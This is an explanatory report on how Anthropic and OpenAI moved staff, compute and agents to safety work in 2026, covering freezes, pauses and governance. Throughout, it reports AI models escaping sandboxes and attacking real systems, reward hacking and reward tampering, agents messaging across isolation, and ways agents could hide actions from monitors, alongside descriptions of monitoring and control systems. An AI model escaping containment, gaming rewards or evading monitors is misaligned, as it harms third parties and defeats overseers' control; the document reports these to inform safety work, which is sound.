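# Moving AI company researchers from capabilities to safety work in an emergency

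## What moving staff to safety means and what a lab has to move

Emergency redeployment means temporarily moving a company's existing staff, within days or weeks, from work that makes AI models stronger, or from ordinary product work, to work that keeps those models from causing harm. The companies that would do this are frontier developers, also called labs, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; and Google DeepMind, the part of Google that makes Gemini. Emergency redeployment was hypothetical until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the move.

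Redeployment, unlike hiring, moves people the company already employs. New hires may know more about safety, but recruiting usually takes months, and they then have to learn the company's code and tools. A company can also call in outsiders. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Such a review may find things that insiders miss, but it doesn't move any of the company's own staff to safety work.

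A pause in training may free up engineers and chips, but it doesn't give anyone new work. During its April 2026 freeze, Anthropic stopped all changes to its models' training tasks for roughly a month. The freeze moved staff to safety work only because the company also asked the people who had built those tasks to spend the time testing and fixing them.

A lab can also move resources from one safety project to another. In May 2026 Anthropic recorded such a change in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals. It moved the target date for the first phase of two experimental security projects from May 15 to September 30 because it preferred to use the resources to harden its existing systems broadly. That may have been sensible, but nothing in the entry suggests that any resources came from capabilities work.

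The idea of a large, sudden move comes from writing about "crunch time", which is what some writers on AI risk call the months or few years just before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In his 2022 essay *How Might We Align Transformative AI If It's Developed Very Soon?*, Holden Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that expects to build such a system within about a year and has a lead over its rivals, and he asked how it should use that lead. The case for a big effort at that point is that safety researchers would finally have the dangerous models, or similar ones, to study, and strong AI to help with the work.

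*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. A fictional lab, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its newest model is working against it. In one ending the lab keeps racing. In the slowdown ending it restricts the model, brings outside researchers into its alignment effort (work on making a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend), and returns to a kind of model whose reasoning people can read. This is a mixed case by the definition above, because the alignment effort grows but much of the added talent comes from outside. The scenario is therefore weak evidence on whether a lab could do the same with its own capabilities staff.

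There is also an argument against waiting until the last moment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts. In the model, safety knowledge that the lab gains early lowers the danger in every later month, so it is better to put the effort in early. This result depends on assumptions, including that the danger ends when the period does.

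### Capabilities work, safety work and the jobs that are both

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make models able to do more. One example is writing automatically scored programming problems for a model to practise on.

Safety work is meant to keep models from causing harm. Anthropic's roadmap divides the technical part by the source of the harm. Alignment covers harm a model causes of its own accord, safeguards cover people who use a model for dangerous purposes, and security covers theft, sabotage or manipulation of the model itself. One alignment and containment job from the summer of 2026 was to build a classifier, a program that sorts what it observes into categories, to watch models under test. When a model tries to escape its test environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A typical security job from the spring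 was to make the company's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default.

Reliability work keeps services running, for example by making sure a chatbot stays up when a data centre fails. Most of it is not safety work in the sense used here. Anthropic gave only a combined number for the engineers it sent to security, reliability and privacy, so the number who went to safety work proper was probably below 150.

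Some jobs are both capabilities and safety work, and the clearest example is repairing flawed training tasks. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model earns a reward for successful behaviour, and an RL environment is a training task together with its scoring. Sometimes flawed scoring lets the model collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Sometimes the task has no honest solution. An engineer who repairs the environment makes the model more skilled, because it practises the task instead of learning tricks, and also stops the environment from training the model to cheat.

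To test how much that lesson matters, Anthropic deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier training or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated security exercises, the model showed a propensity to break out of its simulated sandbox (a walled-off test computer) and attack simulated systems belonging to others. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. All 80 environments were faulty, whereas Anthropic had flagged only a little over a tenth of those in its production mix. The experiment is therefore good evidence that faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much they produce in practice.

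Building better reward models is another job of this kind. A reward model scores another model's answers where no automatic check exists, for instance on the quality of an explanation. Better scoring makes the product more useful and can also be used to reward honesty, but such rewards are easy to get wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. They had seen other signs of reward hacking too, and they rolled back three days of training to remove the habits. Designing a reward that resists such gaming improves both the product and the model's honesty.

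The overlap makes redeployment easier, because an RL engineer already has the skills to start on environment repair. It also makes a move harder for outsiders to judge. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

### How a lab makes a model, and who does it

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, which gives it general knowledge and fluency. Pretraining researchers choose the data, model design and schedule, and infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

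The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns to carry out tasks. At Anthropic, individual staff "own" the environments they built. Separate teams check the quality of environments and monitor training runs, and an alignment training team works with the RL team to improve the environments. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. People had to decide whether each flagged environment was faulty, and some dismissed real faults as false alarms.

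Testing overlaps with training. Evaluation staff measure what the model can do, including whether it could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Alignment researchers look for deception and reckless behaviour. Outside bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, also run tests.

Release involves the product engineers who build the applications and the staff who protect them. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic described its Safeguards organization as the part of the company that builds deployment infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms in place and maintains user policies. A research team that works closely with Safeguards was recruiting "pragmatic research scientists and engineers with strong experimental skills", a description that would fit many people in pretraining or RL. Security engineers support all of these stages, since a thief or a misbehaving model could strike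 at any of them.

In a crisis, a lab could move several groups of staff with different skills to safety work. Product engineers know how to build and harden software, while pretraining and RL researchers know how models learn. Anthropic moved people from both groups in the spring of 2026.

### People, compute and AI agents

A lab that wants to do more safety work quickly can shift people, compute (the chips and running time used for training and research) and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

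The best recent staff count is for Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). EconoTimes took the number from the registration filing for Anthropic's initial public offering. It covers the whole company, including sales and operations. Neither Anthropic's August account nor its roadmap gives a count of safety staff. The 150 engineers Anthropic moved equal just under 3 percent of the September total, and they were a somewhat larger share when they moved because the company was smaller then.

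How fast the company grew matters as much as its size. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reported from the same company's amended filing that headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At least four in five employees had therefore been there less than 21 months. Employees this new may be used to change, but few of them can have worked in more than one or two parts of the company.

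OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ several thousand people, and neither publishes a regular count of its safety staff. Alphabet, Google's parent, does not report Google DeepMind's headcount separately. The best-known figure for OpenAI dates from August 2024, when Kokotajlo, a critic who had left the company and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, told *Fortune* that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence. His count covered a narrow group concerned with long-term risk and left out much of the work on misuse and security. Comparing the labs is difficult because a total that includes security engineers and content-policy staff could be many times larger than one that includes only alignment researchers.

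Staff are expensive, but a company that moves them to safety work mainly gives up the work they would otherwise have done. Wages at Anthropic came to more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. At that average, 150 engineers cost about $15 million a month whether they build features or fix security holes.

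Compute is in some ways easier to move. Anthropic's filing, as Gan quotes it, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. But according to the same filing, demand has historically exceeded capacity, so more for one use means less for another, and some leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit the company's needs poorly if those needs change. Gan's model assumes, for a worked example, that 50 percent of compute starts in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent with customers. These shares are not measurements of any lab. Gan found that at least 73 percent of compute spending in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that customers get less than the 45 percent in the model.

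A promise of compute is also easier to make than to keep. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 it disbanded the team in charge of that research.

AI agents are the newest resource a lab has to move. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers the companies' own figures on their use. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and by November OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the first counts agents running at once and the second measures time worked. According to Rai, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, overtook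 the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock awards, in April 2026.

A manager can give an AI agent a new task in minutes, without the retraining or career concerns involved in moving a researcher, and agents already do some safety work well. Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking the company's safeguards with outsiders who had tried to break the same safeguards for rewards. Over eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 pairings and tied the other. It took one to two days, while the human contest had taken weeks to months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, and the task had a clear measure of success, which much alignment research lacks.

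Even with agents, a lab still needs people. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. They also report that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which staff read about 50. Adding thousands of agents to safety work without adding people would leave more sessions waiting and more flagged records unread. Pistillo and colleagues also worry that an agent with bad aims could sabotage the tests meant to expose it. If the emergency began with a model misbehaving, the lab would have reason to distrust its agents when it most wanted their help, and its staff would have to do the checking.

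## What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

Anthropic moved staff to safety work in early April 2026, about three months before it learned that its models had broken into real computer systems. OpenAI took its largest steps from July onwards, after its agents attacked another company. Anthropic mainly moved people, while OpenAI mainly halted computing work until it could run it more safely, although it also put more than 250 people on a security sprint.

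### Anthropic's security effort in the spring

Anthropic says its security team directed the whole company towards hardening its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos, a new class of Claude model, was capable enough that well-funded attackers would want it. Employees were running autonomous agents on a scale that traditional access rules and monitoring could not handle, and new infrastructure was going up too quickly for a security effort of fixed size to cover.

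Besides the 150 or so product engineers, Anthropic rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic has not said how many researchers moved or what they did there. That is the biggest gap in the record, because losing pretraining and RL researchers would slow capabilities work most directly.

Much of the work Anthropic lists is fairly ordinary software engineering. Staff cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that an intruder who steals one account can reach less. They made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, retired old configurations and shared services, and recorded more of what happens on each machine so that odd behaviour would show up at once.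 An engineer who had built features for Claude's apps could probably do most of this without learning any alignment research, which may be one reason the company could redirect so many people at the same time.

Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its former work. Most had met theirs by early summer, so their postings lasted two or three months. Anthropic has not published the criteria or said when the last teams went back.

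Anthropic described all this publicly on August 31, in a post mostly about its models' break-ins, but it had moved the 150 engineers in April, before it knew of any of those incidents, so the move was not a response to them. It began looking for incidents only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and it reported the first three on July 30. One incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling records for METR.

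### The freeze on training environments

The month-long freeze on changes to RL environments also began in April, but for different reasons. One was that Anthropic staff discovered they had accidentally trained on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, in a fraction of training runs. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because developers read the reasoning for signs of deception or bad intent, and a model may learn to hide its actual reasoning if training rewards or penalizes what it writes there. Staff traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments, and found other faults there caused by messy code that had built up over time.

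By spring 2026, Anthropic's automated review of RL environments was also flagging faults faster than people could fix or filter them. Anthropic had started building monitoring tools for RL after Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it had noticed only late in training. Those tools grew from a handful of classifiers into the automated review, which covered every environment before and during training.

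During the freeze, Anthropic's environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, while environment owners tested and repaired their own environments. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, which includes technical measures to make accidental training on chain of thought less likely. The company also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to be recertified before it could enter another training run. Reviewers flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in the production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

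Asking owners to repair their own environments takes less time than almost any other redeployment, because they already know the code and what the task was meant to teach. But they are judging their own work, so the second certification is important. Certification can also fail through human error. Reviewers had dismissed some real faults, so the company has since been tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

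It is unclear how much the freeze slowed the development of Anthropic's models. The freeze stopped changes to environments, but Anthropic does not report halting any training run in April. Although new environments presumably arrived late, a model learns more from a working task than from a broken one, so better training may have made up for some of the delay.

The freeze's safety benefit is also uncertain. Anthropic suspects that its investment in environment quality prevented worse incidents. The experiment with 80 deliberately chosen faulty environments supports the idea behind the freeze, but nobody has published results comparing the same model trained on the mix before and after the repairs. In the incidents, the models had also shown what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, reading evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic later found instances of this in RL,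 but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour did reduce it. Repairing faulty tasks may therefore reduce cheating more than it reduces biased reasoning.

### What Anthropic's effort missed

The spring work focused on Anthropic's own systems and its training. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies run. Staff watched some high-risk evaluations live, but they generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the records after the tests had finished.

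All four incidents happened in such tests. One outside partner had built the exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and in some runs Claude attacked real organizations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Better defences inside Anthropic would not have prevented these incidents, because the models were working on someone else's network. In April the company had assigned its people to the threats it was thinking about, which were thieves and agents on its own machines. A fast redeployment is likely to have this weakness, because managers in a hurry assign people to the dangers they already have in mind.

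Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused internal ones. Staff moved the riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models try to escape, to find and patch weaknesses. The company also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while staff built a version of its escape-blocking classifier designed not to teach the model to evade it. By August 31 most RL had resumed, but some risky environments still needed manual review and others needed an updated classifier.

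Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Before the real test, testers should have the model try to break out of the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. They should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task often look for a way around it. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access. In the incidents, the false claim that it had no access may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

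Anthropic tested whether its new protections would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. A new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents as simulations. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in the behaviours under test roughly 30 percent of the time. That is an improvement, but 30 percent is still high, and models may act differently in simulations than in real settings.

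Anthropic has not given a staff count comparable to the spring's 150 engineers for its work after the incidents. METR's independent review was initially planned to run for eight weeks.

### OpenAI halts and restarts its models

In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited and secure way of executing code fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart.

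OpenAI had a separate worry about Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 7 it said it would slow Astra's development because the model might be capable enough at cyberattacks to cross the highest threshold in the company's safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18 it disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned frontier RL run while it tested safeguards in smaller runs. It restarted that run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

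OpenAI gave more than one reason for slowing down. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made the work more urgent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". On his blog thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took that remark as a sign that misbehaving models had led OpenAI to pause, perhaps more than the attack had. He quoted Joshua Saxe, who attributed the pause to self-interest, since no company wants to train models that keep hacking out of their containers. Mowshowitz partly agreed but still gave OpenAI credit for making a sacrifice. If Saxe is right, the episode is weak evidence that a lab would stop when its models were still useful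 and the danger was less visible.

OpenAI set tougher conditions for restarting work. Any workload that ran model-written code now needed stronger isolation, and OpenAI arranged its network so that one compromised service would not by itself open a path to the internet. Astra and all cyber-related work had to meet the strictest standard. On August 18 a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads first. This resembles a redeployment, even if nobody changes jobs, because for some weeks safety researchers had priority for scarce secure computing.

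Monitoring took compute as well. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators that use more compute. These look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Research staff, including those who normally work on making models stronger, may therefore be on call for safety.

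OpenAI estimates that all this takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down* that this is not 20 percent of all the company's internal inference. If OpenAI monitored half of its internal inference, the overhead would be 10 percent of the total, but it has not published what share it monitors. The estimate is unrelated to the 20 percent of compute that the company pledged to alignment research in 2023.

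Altman told Heath that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, according to thezvi's quotation of the interview. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes resources moving towards safety. Neither Altman nor OpenAI has given an amount. Altman also said that the company still expected to release great new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. One new model, Astra, came out in early September.

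OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and checked whether a model would go after the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, including changes made before and during RL, so the two-week pause could at most have added to their effect.

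Anthropic did not follow with a comparable pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company argued its guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. Heath thought Anthropic's alignment work might be ahead. He also suggested that its internal models might be less capable and not yet have shown the same problems, or that it might be seeing warning signs it had not discussed.

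### How many people OpenAI moved

OpenAI has published no figure for researchers moved from capabilities work to alignment, monitoring or containment, but it has published figures for a security sprint. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that took precedence over everything except critical business operations. The effort mobilized more than 250 people from Security, Research and Applied, the part of the company that builds products, across more than 100 service areas.

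Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a different figure in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the company had put 25 percent of its production engineers on securing itself and had used Astra to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems. He may have meant the same sprint, though neither he nor OpenAI has said so. Neither figure is a count of people who moved from capabilities to safety work. The 250 include security staff who were already doing this kind of work, and Brockman did not say how many production engineers there are. The work was meant to protect OpenAI's systems, and it does little to change how a model behaves once it escapes.

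The sprint is still useful evidence because OpenAI described how it went. Staff first gathered known problems into one backlog while Codex, the company's coding agent, helped build an inventory of systems. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before the inventory was complete. They then had trouble sorting and routing problems. At first, people had to find out by hand which team owned a faulty system. Agents labelled too many problems as severe, and 37 percent of the findings were duplicates, so staff stopped sending out new ones until the system could filter out repeats. Agents also needed a working copy of each service to test whether a flaw was real, and setting these up slowed the testing.

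Codex generated all the fixes. People set limits on what the agents could change, handled exceptions and checked results. They found that some fixes approved in the code had not reached all the running systems. OpenAI reports that it later had to undo only 0.53 percent of the fixes. This suggests that in a crisis a company with good agents may need reassigned staff less to write code than to identify who owns what and judge which problems are real. If the reassigned staff had security experience, they would be quicker at judging problems than at identifying owners.

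OpenAI had also made a smaller move in the first quarter, when, Brockman told Stratechery, some of its best engineers sprinted to design a more secure sandbox from first principles. The July escape means either that OpenAI was not using the new sandbox everywhere or that it was not secure enough. The interviewer asked why the company hadn't used its own models to test its sandboxes sooner, since it had been talking about cyber-capable models since February. Brockman replied that less capable models would have made much less progress, though he accepted that a couple of months earlier might also have been the right time. His answer is plausible for finding obscure flaws, but less convincing for checking whether a test environment has a route to the internet, which people could have done without any new model.

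### The September pause

OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed RL training and internal inference on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to September 2, which may be a mistake for September 20. If September 2 is right, OpenAI took more than two weeks to pause.

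During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. According to The Tribune, the agents found new flaws in open-source software that OpenAI relies on and configuration mistakes in its own services. They used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another also exchanged messages. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the new approach as an offline world for training and evaluation.

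The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But a day before OpenAI's post, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

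The September breach came within weeks of OpenAI restarting its largest run under new security requirements. The company had spent the summer focused on hardening its security, but had still left a way out. According to the September account, AI agents did most of the work of finding the holes, and OpenAI has not said how many people stopped other work to help them.

### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
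|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A judgement in April that exposure was growing faster than defences; separately, faulty RL environments and accidental training on chain of thought | The Hugging Face attack in July; Astra's cyber capabilities in August; a research model's internet access in September |
| Who moved | Product engineers; some pretraining and RL researchers. Environment owners repaired their own tasks | Staff from Security, Applied and Research, for the security sprint |
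| How many | About 150 product engineers; no figure for researchers | More than 250, including existing security staff; 25 percent of production engineers, possibly in the same sprint; no figure for alignment work |
| How long | Early April to early summer for most teams; roughly a month for the RL freeze | Two weeks for the RL pause; until August 28 for the largest run; 11 days in September; no length given for the sprint |
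| What stopped | Most new product features; some research; changes to RL environments | Inference with risky tools in research clusters; RL on models meant for release; the largest run; in September, training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| How it ended | Most teams met their exit criteria; repaired environments returned after certification | Work restarted in stages under stricter security; frontier training resumed on October 1 without internet access |
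| Only self-reported | The number of engineers, the exit criteria and whether teams met them, the share of environments flagged | The size and results of the sprint, the cost of monitoring, the shift of compute, the repairs after each pause |

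## Deciding to move: warning signs and who gives the order

Anthropic ordered its spring move before it knew that its models had attacked anyone, because its security team expected the company's defences to fall behind. OpenAI acted mostly after an incident or a worrying test result, usually by halting work. The type of warning largely determines how much time managers have, which matters because moving people takes far longer than stopping a training run.

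### Warning signs

A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a company promises to add protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused Astra work that fell short of its new controls while it kept testing the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on September 1, so it responded 25 days sooner by acting on the preliminary result.

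Thresholds are imperfect alarms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that capabilities can appear abruptly, that thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Thresholds also apply only to the model, so a company with weak defences may be in trouble well before its model reaches one.

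An incident is harder to dispute, but by then the harm has usually started. Even so, the early stages of an incident may give warning of what follows. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test favored the system, since OpenAI built it knowing what the attack looked like.

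Misaligned behaviour in training can give a warning before anyone outside is hurt. In September, when a research model got online by exploiting a fault in DNS (the system that turns internet names into addresses), OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, dates this to September 20 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so OpenAI probably took less than two weeks to pause.

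Forecasts give the most time to act but are the easiest to doubt. Anthropic's April judgement was a forecast, and OpenAI described its security sprint similarly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The two largest staff moves on record were therefore both based on forecasts, while the incidents and test results led mainly to halts.

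Perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has proposed as a safety metric, could make such forecasts less vague. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). At about 0.76, a model began solving open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. A lab could track its models' scores and start moving staff before they reach that range. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He concedes that training a model to reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a model could become dangerous with no change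 in its score.

### What the frameworks and laws require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, but none provides for moving staff from capabilities to safety work.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to requiring a halt. At the High level, the company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. This rule did not stop all work on Astra in August. OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, and some of its training and evaluations already met the new controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Meeting those controls took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research, but the framework did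 not specify who would do that work.

Another clause is more useful for an early move, because OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. The company also requires a safety review before a model passes from research to internal use, and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A failed review could prompt a manager to move people, but the company has committed only to holding the model back.

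Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and its Responsible Scaling Policy now makes any slowdown depend on what rivals verifiably do, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Its roadmap commits it to extending its current protections against weapons misuse to more uses of its models if those models could significantly help attackers make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19. The roadmap also discusses staff in general terms. Many of its goals need people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines, and Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function". That may help a manager who is asking another department for engineers, but it doesn't oblige the department to send any.

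The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the danger is and draws up a response plan. The plan could include transferring staff, but the framework doesn't call for that.

The California and New York laws are mainly about disclosure, and neither requires a company to move staff. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, also imposes reporting duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California law, describes an incident response plan and teams that investigate and contain incidents, but not how the company would find more people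 if those teams were too small. California can penalize a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework, so a lab that wrote a staff transfer into its framework would be making a promise the state could enforce. That may be one reason for a cautious legal department to leave it out.

### Who can give the order

A security chief can usually cut off access or stop a risky test without asking anyone. OpenAI has given on-call staff a similar power and built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

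Nobody has a comparable switch for reassigning people. A security chief doesn't normally manage product engineers or pretraining researchers, and has to persuade the people who do. Anthropic's security team did direct the whole company in April, presumably with the chief executive's backing, although the company has not said who approved it. A research chief can reassign researchers directly and knows which of them could do the work, but is usually also responsible for the next model's schedule and so has a reason to wait.

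The chief executive can move both groups. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions under the Preparedness Framework and is responsible for resourcing it, including extra work on safeguards. That authority is broad enough to cover a redeployment. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, only makes recommendations. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The group can fast-track its review of an urgent risk, but this saves time only if leadership then acts. A chief executive can't compel people to stay or make them good at unfamiliar work.

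OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision or mandating a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee may demand reports and review decisions. In principle, the board could therefore order a redeployment that management opposed. But boards depend heavily on management for information, and few directors would know which engineers to move. The board is more likely to forbid a release until certain work is done and leave the staffing to managers.

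Governments have less power than companies to order researchers to move to safety work. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the reporting laws assume the state can contain and repair what companies report, but do not specify how. Anthropic believes policymakers may need to target the pace of AI development directly, and plans to publish a proposal, or explain why it has not, by January 15, 2027. A legal limit on pace would free researchers from some capabilities work, but the company would still decide whether to move them to safety work.

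### How early the order has to come

Most of Anthropic's teams needed two to three months to meet their exit criteria. If that is typical, the order has to come two to three months before the danger. If OpenAI had ordered such a move on August 7, when it first warned about Astra, the work would have finished between early October and early November, five to ten weeks after the company placed Astra at the Critical level. To finish by September 1, the work would have had to start in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

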